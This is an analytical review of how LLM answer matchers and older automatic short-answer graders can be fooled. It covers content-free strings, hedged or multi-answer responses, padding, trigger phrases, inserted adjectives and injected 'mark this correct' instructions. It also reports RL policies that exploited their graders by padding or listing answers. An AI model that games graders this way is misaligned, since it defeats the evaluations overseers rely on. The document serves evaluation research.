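Zhao and colleagues tested twelve matchers from 2024 and 2025, but not DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B, which Chandak and colleagues used for their rankings. Chandak and colleagues claim only that recent models can be trusted, so they could reply that only older models have this weakness.

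Lyu and colleagues' audit covers two models from 2026, both with open weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single bracket as the answer to 84.7% of the problems, an opener on 3.2%, and no other string on more than 0.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, with the same prompt, accepted no string on more than 1.5%. So a recent matcher can reject nearly every string and still accept one on most problems, and testers will find that string only if they happen to try it.

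Lyu and colleagues wanted to see whether a policy would exploit a string that its matcher accepted about 10% of the time. They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because it accepted at least one string that often, so it was not picked at random from recent models. The clean result for Qwen3.8-27B covers only 14 strings, one for each kind of response. A string's acceptance rate can differ from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points, so a different bracket or opener might have been accepted more often.

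A search found no replications on closed models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, the matcher for two evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index. The rates for GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 don't show whether their successors still accept empty responses.

### Where the two views part

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Zhao and colleagues' kappa figures show that several matchers grade ordinary attempts about as people do. Chandak and colleagues did not claim to have tested matchers on any other kind of response.

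There is disagreement over whether the weakness extends to responses that contain an answer. Padded and hedged responses give the matcher something to compare with the reference, so a matcher that accepts a lone colon may still reject "Madrid, or possibly Barcelona". Khatore and colleagues found that such responses mostly lost credit.

Another question is whether the matcher really uses the reference, which Chandak and colleagues' argument depends on. A matcher that accepts a colon when the reference is "12" can't have compared the response with the reference properly. If it works out its own answer instead, it needs to be able to solve the problem after all, and the main advantage of having a reference is lost.

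The two views also differ on whether tests with fixed responses predict what happens in training, where the policy's responses keep changing. Even a matcher's known weaknesses predict this imperfectly. The policy first exploited the string with the highest false positive rate in only 6 of the 12 main training runs where Lyu and colleagues saw a policy exploit its matcher.

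## Whether padding, several answers or contradictions raise the score

Khatore and colleagues predicted that long responses, and vague responses with several answers, would score higher than plain ones. Scores mostly fell instead, so they concluded that answer matching is generally robust to low-effort manipulation. Their figures show that hedging is a bad tactic for an examinee that often knows the answer, but they are less conclusive for one that doesn't. In a separate audit, a matcher accepted most of the vague wrong answers it received.

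### The experiment

GPT-4.1 mini and the weaker Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. A search for phrases such as "which of the following" removed questions that make no sense without their options. GPT-4.1 mini then sorted the rest into quantitative questions, which require calculation, and qualitative ones. This left 1,962 quantitative and 1,405 qualitative questions from MMLU-Pro, and 92 quantitative and 106 qualitative questions from GPQA Diamond.

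Each examinee answered every question under a plain prompt and three others, one each for padding, several answers and contradictions. The multi-answer prompt told the examinee to consider giving several answers if it was unsure, and to stay vague enough to game a matcher. Only the contradiction prompt supplied the answer options. The multi-answer and contradiction prompts included the example about Madrid and Barcelona, because the examinees were much worse at writing vague multi-answer responses without an example.

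GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B then graded the responses on both the binary and the continuous scale. These matchers were prompted to be "a strict grader" and to judge only whether the response's content agreed with the reference. The prompt had no rule for responses with several answers, so the results show how each model treats them by default when told to be strict. All four models are small and inexpensive, and Khatore and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2025, so the results don't cover newer matchers.

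### Multi-answer responses on GPQA Diamond

Khatore and colleagues report that plain responses scored higher on average than padded, multi-answer or contradictory ones in every comparison except some with Gemma-2-2B on GPQA Diamond. They give detailed figures only for multi-answer responses on GPQA Diamond. For padding and contradictions, they show charts of average scores and say the results were similar.

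The attack success rates were as follows. Each column gives the examinee and the type of question.

| Scoring | Matcher | GPT-4.1 mini, qualitative | GPT-4.1 mini, quantitative | Qwen2.5-7B, qualitative | Qwen2.5-7B, quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Qwen3-4B | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.076 |
| Binary | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| Binary | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
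| Binary | Gemma-2-2B | 0.028 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Continuous | Qwen3-4B | 0.189 | 0.174 | 0.475 | 0.360 |
| Continuous | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.415 | 0.489 |
| Continuous | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.207 | 0.217 | 0.349 | 0.348 |
| Continuous | Gemma-2-2B | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.236 | 0.283 |

Under binary scoring, hedging turned a rejection into an acceptance on fewer than one question in ten. Cohen's d takes the losses into account as well:

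| Scoring | Matcher | GPT-4.1 mini, qualitative | GPT-4.1 mini, quantitative | Qwen2.5-7B, qualitative | Qwen2.5-7B, quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Qwen3-4B | 0.093 | −0.535 | −0.242 | 0.032 |
| Binary | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.130 | −0.578 | −0.111 | −0.212 |
| Binary | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.120 | −0.657 | −0.080 | −0.102 |
| Binary | Gemma-2-2B | 0.240 | −0.337 | 0.300 | 0.127 |
| Continuous | Qwen3-4B | −0.239 | −0.793 | 0.224 | 0.111 |
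| Continuous | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.044 | −0.478 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Continuous | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.065 | −0.484 | 0.143 | 0.067 |
| Continuous | Gemma-2-2B | −0.139 | −0.595 | 0.074 | −0.131 |

The large drops all occurred when GPT-4.1 mini answered quantitative questions. The reference answer to these questions is usually a number or formula, which a vague response tends to omit. In the lithium example, the hedged response no longer mentions one-ninth, so it contains nothing that matches the reference. The changes for Qwen2.5-7B were small, and mostly upward under continuous scoring.

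### The Gemma matcher

The attack success rate of 0 in the first table belongs to the worst matcher, Gemma-2-2B. Its binary scores on GPQA Diamond were far above those of the other matchers and sometimes reached a perfect 1.0. On GPT-4.1 mini's quantitative responses, its success rate of 0 and d of −0.337 are what one would get if it accepted all 92 plain responses and 87 of the hedged ones. The plain responses would then already have a perfect score, which hedging couldn't raise. The other matchers gave the same responses much lower scores, so Gemma was most likely accepting wrong answers before any manipulation.

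Gemma's positive values have a similar explanation. A d of 0.240 corresponds to a case where 103 of 106 plain responses and all 106 hedged ones were accepted. Three extra acceptances produce a noticeable d because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, which is very small when nearly every score is 1.

Chandak and colleagues found that small Qwen models make good matchers. The Gemma result shows that this isn't true of every small model, and that an attack success rate means little without the plain score. Khatore and colleagues suggest that a matcher's size may matter more than the examinee's tactic.

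### Checking the claims against the figures

Twelve of the 32 values of d are positive, and eight of those come from matchers other than Gemma. This seems to conflict with the statement that only Gemma's results on GPQA Diamond favoured manipulated responses. Khatore and colleagues also report that every comparison was statistically significant at the 0.05 level and most at 0.001.

For two groups of n responses each, the test statistic is approximately

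t = d × √(n / 2),

and it has to exceed about 2 in size to be significant. When Qwen3-4B graded Qwen2.5-7B's quantitative responses on the binary scale, d was 0.032 with 92 responses in each group, so t is about 0.2. The counts make the same point. The attack success rate of 0.076 means that seven responses gained credit, and a d this small is only possible if six others lost it. Nobody could distinguish seven gains and six losses from chance.

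To be significant, d must be at least about 0.27 in absolute value with 106 questions, or about 0.29 with 92. Nine of the 32 values are that large. Eight are the drops for GPT-4.1 mini on quantitative questions, and the ninth is a rise of 0.300 for Gemma. The test that Khatore and colleagues describe treats the two sets of responses as separate groups. A test that paired the two responses to each question could be more sensitive.

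Pooling may explain part of the mismatch. The main charts average the binary scores over both examinees. Averaging the values of d in the same way makes all the binary results negative except Gemma's on qualitative questions, which fits the claim about direction. The claim about significance still fails, because none of the other three matchers shows a significant drop on qualitative questions. Pooling the two types of question as well makes all three drops significant under binary scoring, but under continuous scoring the drops with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B as matchers are still too small to be significant. These calculations are rough, and pooling overstates the evidence because it counts each question twice.

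The very low p-values probably come mostly from MMLU-Pro, which has 1,405 questions, enough to make an effect size (d) of about 0.07 significant. Hedging may well lower scores there, but a difference that small would matter little to an examinee.

The GPQA results also contain noise from the questions themselves. The two subsets add up to 198 questions, the entire benchmark, so the keyword search removed none. The human annotators in Chandak and colleagues' study had found only 126 of these questions suitable for answer matching. On the other 72, a low score may reflect a question that nobody could answer without the options.

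### What a lower score can mean

A matcher is robust to hedging if it gives hedged responses no more credit than they deserve. Testing this requires knowing how many of those responses deserve credit, but Khatore and colleagues did not have people grade them. A drop in the score could therefore mean that the matcher rejected attempts to hedge or that the responses had become worse.

Suppose that 40% of an examinee's plain responses are correct, and that the matcher's false positive and false negative rates are both 5%. The expected score is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.41. Now suppose the examinee hedges, which reduces its correct responses to 20% and raises the matcher's false positive rate to 20% because the vague responses seem plausible. The expected score is then 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.35. The score falls by six points even though the matcher accepts wrong answers four times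 as often, so a lower score doesn't show that the matcher is robust to hedging.

The multi-answer prompt makes this scenario likely. It tells the examinee "you do not need to provide an accurate answer" and suggests giving several answers only when unsure, but then requires every response to be vague. An examinee that follows it will be vague even when it knows the answer, which a sensible person trying to raise a score would not do. A better test would have the examinee answer normally when confident and hedge only on the rest, or add a second candidate to an existing plain response without changing anything else.

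This problem affects the contradiction test less. In this test the examinee was given the options, so it should have been able to include the correct answer more often than in a plain response. If the matchers had given credit for any mention of the correct answer, the contradictory responses should have scored higher. They scored lower, which is the best evidence in the study that these matchers detect a conflict instead of stopping at the first match. The evidence would be stronger if someone had checked that the responses put the correct answer first. The examinee had to pick the "most correct" option itself, and when it picked wrongly, the response contained two wrong answers.

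Khatore and colleagues describe padding as added length without a change in content, but the prompt made the examinee write a new answer of 10 to 15 sentences. Writing more might help it work out the problem or give it more chances to make a mistake. The lower scores therefore reflect both the length and any other changes in the answers.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, avoided this by adding the same innocuous text to existing responses. They tested judges that choose the better of two responses without a reference answer. They measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Padding thus swayed the weak judge far more than the strong ones, though it swayed both. Neither study graded the same padded responses with and without the reference, which would show how much of this bias the reference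 removes.

All the manipulation prompts were also fixed, and the examinee never saw a score or tried a second wording. Khatore and colleagues call for tests with attacks that search for responses a given matcher wrongly accepts. With content-free responses, the same matcher can reject one opening phrase and accept another, so a low-effort tactic that fails on average may still work with a particular wording.

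### Binary and continuous scoring

Khatore and colleagues conclude that binary scoring is more robust than continuous scoring, because it produced lower attack success rates and average scores. But the comparison of success rates isn't fair, because a rise of only a tenth counts as a success under continuous scoring. The continuous rate would tend to be higher even if the two scales were equally hard to exploit.

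When GPT-4.1 mini graded Qwen2.5-7B's quantitative responses, hedging raised the continuous score on 48.9% of the questions, the highest rate in the table, but the average score hardly changed (d = 0.057). If scores varied at random and seldom tied, about half of them would rise without any manipulation. The study didn't include a second plain response to each question as a baseline.

A scale with partial credit gives higher scores to plain responses as well as hedged ones, so higher average scores don't show whether it gives hedged responses an advantage. Averaged over all 16 combinations of matcher, examinee and question type, d is −0.14 under both binary and continuous scoring. Gemma's binary scores distort that average, and without Gemma it is −0.22 for binary and −0.12 for continuous scoring.

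The difference comes from the weaker examinee. Excluding Gemma, hedging changed GPT-4.1 mini's scores by an average d of about −0.32 under binary scoring and −0.35 under continuous scoring. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was −0.12 under binary scoring but +0.11 under continuous scoring, where all six values were positive. None of the six is individually significant, and they aren't independent, since the three matchers graded the same responses. But the pattern makes sense, because hedging can't lower the score much on answers that would usually have been wrong, and a few tenths of partial credit for sounding close can raise it. The evidence therefore does favour binary scoring, though for a reason that the attack success rates don't show.

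Partial credit can also encourage the wrong behaviour in training. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents, with a reward that combined the correctness of the final answer with a rubric score for the reasoning. When responses with wrong final answers could also earn the rubric part, the average benchmark score was 57.1, compared with 59.0 when only correct responses could earn it. The combined reward still ended up higher, and the paper explains that this version pushed the model towards listing names from the document that resembled the right ones.

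### When listing answers pays

Whether listing several answers is worthwhile depends on how the matcher grades a list. Suppose an examinee gives candidate A a probability of 0.40, B 0.25 and C 0.15, leaving 0.20 for answers it hasn't thought of. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so A is right on 40% of such questions. The table shows the examinee's average score if it names one, two or three candidates.

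| Answers given | Any match counts | Conflicting answers earn nothing | Credit divided by number of answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A, B | 0.65 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

If a response is marked correct when any of its answers matches the reference, each additional answer adds its own probability of being right, so the examinee does best by listing as many as possible. This doubles its score from 0.40 to 0.80 without it knowing anything more. Rejecting responses that contain conflicting answers eliminates the gain. Dividing the credit among the answers also removes the incentive, because the examinee then earns the average of their probabilities, which can't exceed the highest one.

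F1, a standard way of scoring lists, comes close but doesn't quite work here. It combines precision, the share of the listed answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that are listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a list of k answers includes the one correct answer, recall is 1 and precision is 1/k, so F1 is 2/(k + 1). For a list of two, F1 is 2/3, and the examinee's expected score is 0.65 × 2/3 = 0.43, slightly more than for answering only A. Under F1, giving two answers has a higher expected score than giving one whenever the second is more than half as likely to be correct as the first.

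Real matchers are less consistent than any of these rules. If a matcher gives average credit c to a list containing the right answer, listing all three candidates earns 0.80c, which beats 0.40 when c is above 0.5. An examinee with three equally likely candidates would gain from listing them all if c were above one-third. So a matcher that accepts 40% of such lists would reward listing by an examinee that is mostly guessing, but not by one that is fairly confident.

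The same incentive appears in training, even when the graders are simple programs. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and tried rewarding any response that contained the reference answer. The model often wrote long responses that surrounded the correct answer with irrelevant information. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports excessively long answers under a reward called exact match, and switched to F1 to discourage them. An exact comparison would have rejected those answers, so the check was presumably looser than its name suggests.

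*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports this problem in a model trained to name the emotions in a video. Naming more emotions made a match more likely, and the model produced long lists. The paper tests three penalties for naming more emotions than the reference does. If the reference contains a single emotion, two of the penalties divide the credit by the length of the list, and the third gives no credit to a list of more than one emotion. In that case, the penalties match the two rules in the table that stop listing from raising the score.

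### Which rule suits a hedged response

For a question with one answer, rejecting any response that gives competing answers is still the most sensible rule. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research questions, uses this rule, so "Brazil and Italy" would fail as an answer to who won the 1994 World Cup. Questions with several correct answers get an F1 score instead, and a separate category records responses that contain every correct answer plus some wrong ones. This category shows how often a model pads its lists, which a single average would not show.

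Dividing the credit is gentler, and it still partly distinguishes an examinee that narrowed the question down to two candidates from one that had no idea. But it requires the matcher to count the candidates, and vague prose often doesn't contain distinct ones. To grade "Often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", a matcher would have to decide how many values the phrase allows, which is much harder than comparing one answer with another.

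The rule should apply to rival answers, not to every expression of doubt. "Probably Madrid" gives a single answer, and a matcher can grade it like "Madrid". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so hedging is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But a matcher that rejected answers only because they were hedged would reject the 36% of hedged answers that were right and miss the 75.3% of wrong answers that contained no hedge.

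The strict rule penalises good responses to questions that leave out information needed to determine the answer. If someone asks when "the treaty" was signed without saying which one, a helpful response gives the date for each plausible treaty or asks which is meant. In *Wrong with Confidence*, when models attempted such questions, only 5.7% of their answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A matcher that rejects every response with two dates would discourage this further. The remedy is to fix the question, because one stored answer doesn't show the matcher whether another reading was reasonable.

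### Evidence from other matchers

Length alone seems to matter little. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) checked a matcher on 500 facts and found it about 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones. Its rules count a vague but true answer as correct, so this accuracy does not measure whether vague answers should pass.

Extra detail sometimes lowers the score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between a matcher and human graders on Korean legal questions. The matcher's errors tended to favour generic answers over detailed ones. Most of the correct answers it rejected gave more specific detail than a short reference, while the wrong answers it accepted were often generic ones that left out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible.

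*Judging the Judges* similarly found that matchers caught answers with too many items more often than incomplete ones. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B each caught 90.1% of the responses that named too many people or things, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that also includes James I. They caught only 33.9% and 23.3%, respectively, of the answers that the paper calls under-specified. Its example of those is a list with "Edward" and "Mary" in place of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Many people would accept that list, so these figures may exaggerate how easily a truly evasive answer gets through.

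*When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (Sharma and Lall, 2026) provides the most direct human check on list-style answers. It compares two systems that answer questions about long conversations. One retrieves the original messages and tends to give short answers. The other retrieves facts that a language model extracted beforehand, and it gives more of its answers as lists. GPT-4o mini graded both systems' answers against the reference, under instructions to be generous.

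The matcher accepted exactly one of the two answers on 142 questions. Sharma regraded both answers without seeing which system had written them or what the matcher had decided. He left one question ungraded, so the counts below are out of 141. He also marked some answers as partly correct, and the paper reports both strict results, which count these as wrong, and lenient results, which count them as right. The counts below follow from the published figures.

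| Grader | Short answers accepted | List-style answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69 | 72 |
| Human, strict | 64 | 76 |
| Human, lenient | 72 | 91 |

On balance, the matcher gave list-style answers too little credit, whereas successful gaming would have earned them too much. The shortfall was 4 answers under the strict reading of partial answers and 19 under the lenient one. Under the strict reading, the matcher agreed with Sharma about equally often on both systems (81% and 82%). Under the lenient reading, it agreed on 82% of the short answers and 77% of the list-style ones.

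The check has other limits. Sharma had built both systems, and the regrading covered only questions on which the matcher accepted one answer and rejected the other, so it missed any case where the matcher wrongly accepted both. The lists also contained facts retrieved from a conversation, not competing guesses at a single answer. Sharma and Lall cite an earlier audit in which a matcher with a strict prompt agreed with people about equally well on short and long answers, and they suggest that a generous prompt leaves more room for style to influence the verdict.

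Matchers can also mistake a wrong answer for one that merely says too much, an error that would help a padded wrong answer. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark for conversational memory, sorted the errors of two matchers, POLLUX and DeepSeek-R1, by hand. The matchers could label a response "over-informative" if it contained more than the answer required. POLLUX gave this label to 19 wrong answers, about a quarter of all its errors, and DeepSeek-R1 gave it to 11. DeepSeek-R1 also marked 21 wrong answers as correct. In most cases the matcher had misidentified the main point of the response.

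The strongest evidence that vagueness can raise the score comes from a test on LoCoMo, the benchmark that Sharma and Lall also used. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) generated a deliberately wrong answer for each of the benchmark's 1,540 questions, keeping to the right topic but missing the specific facts. GPT-4o mini, with the prompts from published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of these answers. It rejected about 89% of the answers that contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. penfieldlabs works on AI memory and has a stake in the subject, but it published the scripts, so others can repeat the test.

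This result doesn't contradict the low attack success rates in the study by Khatore and colleagues, because they instructed their matchers to be strict. The LoCoMo prompt that Sharma and Lall quote calls for generous grading of an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic", and a vague answer on the right topic meets that standard. The effect on a leaderboard could be large. In Sharma and Lall's comparison, which used about half of the LoCoMo questions, a system that retrieved the three most similar messages scored 59.9%. An examinee that gave only vague wrong answers might have scored slightly higher.

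## Padding and word lists in the grading of students' short answers

Education researchers tested padded and meaningless answers years before anyone used large language models as matchers, and found that these often earned credit. One grader gave full marks to a string of random letters, and another accepted more than half of the long strings of random words. These graders date from before 2025 and work differently from the matchers that score benchmarks today, but a modern matcher could still share some of their weaknesses.

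### Trained graders and prompted matchers

A prompted matcher applies the rule in its prompt without having seen any scored answers to the question.

Developers train a grader by collecting answers that people have scored and adjusting the model until its output comes close to those scores. The grader can learn to use any feature that separates correct from incorrect answers in the training set, even one that has nothing to do with being right. For example, if correct answers tend to be longer, the grader may learn to reward length. This does little harm while students answer honestly, because the correlation still holds, but it fails when a student adds words just to make an answer longer.

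Trained graders also differ in what they compare an answer with. Some developers train a separate model for each question and use no reference answer. Others give the model both the reference and the student's answer, so it can also grade answers to new questions. Another design copies the score of the most similar answer that a person has already graded.

### Shuffled words and random letters

In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (2020), Ding, Riordan and colleagues tested two graders that used no reference answer. They trained both on ten exam questions, each with roughly 1,300 to 1,800 scored answers. One question asks how pandas are similar to koalas and how both differ from pythons. The simpler grader used counts of short letter and word sequences, along with the answer's length. The other was a recurrent neural network, which processes text in order.

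The team then generated 25,000 wrong answers, 1,000 with each of 25 methods. The crudest methods picked letters or words at random. Others strung together sequences of up to five letters or words, taken from general English text or from real student answers. The team also made lists of nouns related to the question, shuffled the words of correct answers, and had GPT-2, an early language model, continue the opening words of student answers.

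An answer counted as accepted if it scored above zero. On average, the simpler grader accepted about 23% of the wrong answers and the neural network 47%. The graders accepted up to 60% of the shuffled answers. Each grader had one question on which it accepted more than 90% of the random letter strings. The string in the paper's title earned full marks because it contains letter pairs such as "ns" and "kg", which were common in correct answers to that chemistry question.

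Partial credit was enough to count toward the 60% figure, so it can't be compared directly with a matcher's false positive rate under binary scoring. Shuffling is an unrealistic way to cheat, because a student needs a correct answer to shuffle. The result mainly shows that word order had little effect on the graders' scores. Strings built from student answers are more relevant to cheating, and both graders accepted them more often than strings built from general English. A student who didn't know the answer could therefore have gained from using the topic's vocabulary.

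Adversarial training, which adds manipulated answers labelled with the correct score to the training set, helped considerably. Adding 1,000 shuffled answers made the simpler grader better at rejecting other kinds of manipulated answers too, though some wrong answers still passed. It also reduced accuracy on real answers less than the alternatives did. Stopping the grader from counting letter sequences and single words blocked most kinds of nonsense completely. However, letter sequences also help a grader recognise "bambboo" as bamboo, so removing them penalises students who spell badly.

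### Longer answers

*A Transformer for SAG* (Willms and Padó, 2022) provides the clearest example of a grader that learned to reward length. Willms and Padó trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to compare student answers with reference answers on two sets of science questions, Beetle and SciEntsBank. In Beetle, the median length was 54 characters for correct answers and 41 for incorrect ones.

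They then repeated each answer once or twice. On new answers to familiar Beetle questions, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted rose from 9.5% to 26.2% with one repetition and 37.6% with two. It also accepted more of the correct answers. At these rates, writing every answer three times would raise the expected score of a student who was right on 40% of the questions from 41% to 61%. Even though it had a reference answer, the grader also accepted 57% of long strings of random words on Beetle and 67% on SciEntsBank, but no more than 5% of short ones.

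Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a newer scorer in which GPT-5 models rate features of a response, such as signs of collaboration, and a regression turns the ratings into a score from 1 to 5. Appending a copy of the response lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 (d = −0.24). In an older trained grader they cite, the same change had raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer but had almost no effect on scores. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised scores slightly (d = 0.16), though it arguably added relevant content.

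This suggests that language models don't necessarily reward length. The study by Khatore and colleagues suggests the same, since padded responses mostly got lower scores. But Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer, and students say in their test how they would handle workplace or personal conflicts, so there are no reference answers to match.

### Trigger phrases

Students could also begin an answer with a short phrase that makes a grader more likely to accept whatever follows. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020), in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, searched for such phrases using the internals of a grader based on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa. The grader received a reference answer with each student answer. The researchers started from a meaningless phrase and repeatedly swapped its words for ones that pushed the grader towards "correct".

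The team searched for phrases mainly using wrong answers from Beetle, then put those phrases in front of wrong answers from SciEntsBank. The team also tried the phrases on a second grader with the same design and training data. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers accepted, with the best phrase for each case.

| SciEntsBank test set | First grader, no phrase | First grader, best phrase | Second grader, no phrase | Second grader, best phrase |
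|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | 12.4 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 32.5 |
| New questions | 27.4 | 37.5 | 27.2 | 50.0 |
| New subjects | 22.0 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 46.1 |

The best phrases included "none would" and "nowhere changes". A student who put "nowhere changes" in front of every answer could expect to pass a test of new questions with a pass mark of 50% without answering anything correctly. This wouldn't work if the answers were arbitrary text, since many of the wrong answers that passed showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic. The figures also somewhat overstate how well a cheat would do, because the team picked the best phrases using their results on the test sets. More importantly, phrases found on one grader worked on another, so keeping a grader secret offers limited protection.

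### Inserted adjectives and adverbs

A teacher would soon notice "nowhere changes" at the start of every answer. Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022), in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading With the Adversarial Usage of Adjectives and Adverbs*, therefore looked for less conspicuous changes. They tried inserting 100 common adjectives and adverbs before the nouns, pronouns and verbs in wrong answers. One SciEntsBank question asks why a seed's root grows before the rest of the plant. The correct answer is that the root takes up water. The grader rejected "The root grew because it needs to help the plant stand up", but accepted it with "immediately" before "needs".

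On SciEntsBank, at least one of the many insertions tried worked on a further 10 to 17% of wrong answers with a grader based on BERT, and on a further 16 to 21% with one based on T5, a newer model. A student in an exam gets only one attempt, so the gain would be smaller unless they had learned beforehand which words worked best.

Seven experienced graders then rated answers on five-point scales. Four saw 30 original answers, and the other three saw the same answers with an inserted word. The altered answers seemed less natural (an average of 3.09 versus 3.68) but hardly more suspicious (1.99 versus 1.85). The graders said they would take action in 14 of 120 ratings of original answers and 5 of 90 ratings of altered ones. The sample was too small to rule out a slight increase in suspicion, and the graders agreed very little on what looked suspicious.

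Many of the successful words appeared mostly in correct answers in the graders' training data. "Higher", the most successful adjective, appeared 75 times in correct training answers and 14 times in incorrect ones. Others, such as "entire", hardly appeared in the training set, although some of these were close in meaning to words common in correct answers.

### Several diagnoses in one answer

Students who don't know the right diagnosis in a medical exam might list several. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tested this on ACTA, a grader that copies the verdict on the most similar human-scored answer if the similarity is high enough. They used 71 questions from a medical student exam, most of which described a patient and asked for something like the likely diagnosis.

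They simulated three strategies: copying words from the patient description, submitting a ChatGPT summary of that description, and mixing correct answers with plausible wrong ones. Under the exam's guidelines, mixed answers should count as incorrect. The table shows the false positive rate for each strategy, in percent. The middle columns give ACTA's results after two kinds of adversarial training, one with examples of all three strategies and one with examples of only the two strategies not being tested.

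| Strategy | ACTA, original | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Summary | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Mixed answers | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 1 |

ACTA graded real answers almost as well as humans did, but it accepted more than four in ten mixed answers. These answers resemble correct ones, and ACTA has no separate step to check for a conflict. Training it on all three strategies removed most of the problem without reducing its accuracy on real answers. Training it on only two also helped against the third when that was summaries or mixed answers, but not when it was copied words. A defence can therefore work against a strategy its developers didn't anticipate, but not reliably.

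GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, rejecting almost every mixed answer but accepting 11% of the copied words. It graded only 100 responses per strategy, so the difference from ACTA's original 6.1% could be due to chance. It was also given only the question and the response, so it was judging without a reference answer to match against. Two other prompts included sample correct answers, but Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues report only that they performed worse overall.

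Copied words sometimes passed. GPT-4's explanations suggest this happened because the model inferred the diagnosis from the question and then treated the response as if it contained that diagnosis.

### A prompted grader on the same questions

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested Qwen2.5-72B as an answer matcher on SciEntsBank. They gave the model the question, the reference answer, the student's answer and a list of possible grades, without training it further. On ordinary answers, its binary verdicts agreed with the human labels only 76% of the time (kappa 0.51).

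They then replaced student answers with fixed text, such as an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct, or praise for the answer's own clarity. The matcher rejected each text more than 90% of the time. The word "solution" earned full or partial credit 9.6% of the time. In one of these cases, the matcher credited the student with an explanation about equal concentrations that was not in the response.

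Replacing the whole answer with an instruction makes the test fairly easy for the grader, because the instruction contains nothing to credit. An instruction attached to a plausible wrong answer would be harder to reject. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *"Important" You should give me full credits!*, found that current language-model graders remain highly vulnerable to inserted instructions.

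Deng and colleagues also used software to replace words with supposed synonyms, which lowered accuracy more than any other change they tried. But the software sometimes changed the meaning, as when it turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which the matcher rightly rejected. In another case it produced text so garbled that even a person might have struggled to grade it. In both published examples a correct answer lost credit, so they provide little evidence about whether a wrong answer could gain any. Full paraphrases had almost no effect on accuracy, or improved it slightly.

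### Which weaknesses could carry over

The weaknesses that came from a particular set of scored answers are the least likely to carry over to a prompted matcher. It was not trained on the chemistry answers in which "kg" was a sign of a good score, the Beetle answers in which length was, or the SciEntsBank answers in which "higher" was, so there is no reason to expect these cues to work on it.

This protection is weaker for matchers that developers have fine-tuned on verdicts, since these are trained graders too. If the correct responses in their training data are longer or use a certain style, they could learn to favor those features. Repeating wrong answers once or twice, as Willms and Padó did, is an easy way to check for this.

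Zhao and colleagues showed with content-free responses that surface cues can also fool prompted matchers. "Thought process:" works much like a trigger phrase, although finding it required no access to the model's internals. Because trigger phrases transferred between graders, an examinee might also be able to find them on a public matcher and use them on a private one. But that transfer was between two graders with the same design and training data, and it might be much weaker between unrelated models.

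The tendency to fill in a missing answer could also carry over to language models, and may even be stronger in one with knowledge of the subject. Unlike ACTA, GPT-4 can infer a diagnosis from a description of a patient, and it sometimes gave the student credit for a diagnosis it had inferred itself. Copied words and topic vocabulary are therefore worth testing on modern matchers, even though they seem likely to fool only much simpler software.

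Mixed answers fooled ACTA because it measured overall similarity. A language model can detect that two diagnoses conflict, but it could have much the same weakness if its prompt allows additional answers.

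## Whether the matcher compares the response with the reference

Chandak and colleagues' case for answer matching assumes that the matcher compares the response with the reference and doesn't need to be able to answer the question. But matchers sometimes appear to solve the question themselves, or to rely on facts they learned in training. When the reference contradicts those facts, many models stop following the reference, but GPT-5 nearly always follows it. It is less clear why some matchers accept responses that contain no answer.

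### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. A matcher that only compares texts should do equally well with either, since its task is to check whether the response agrees with the reference it was given.

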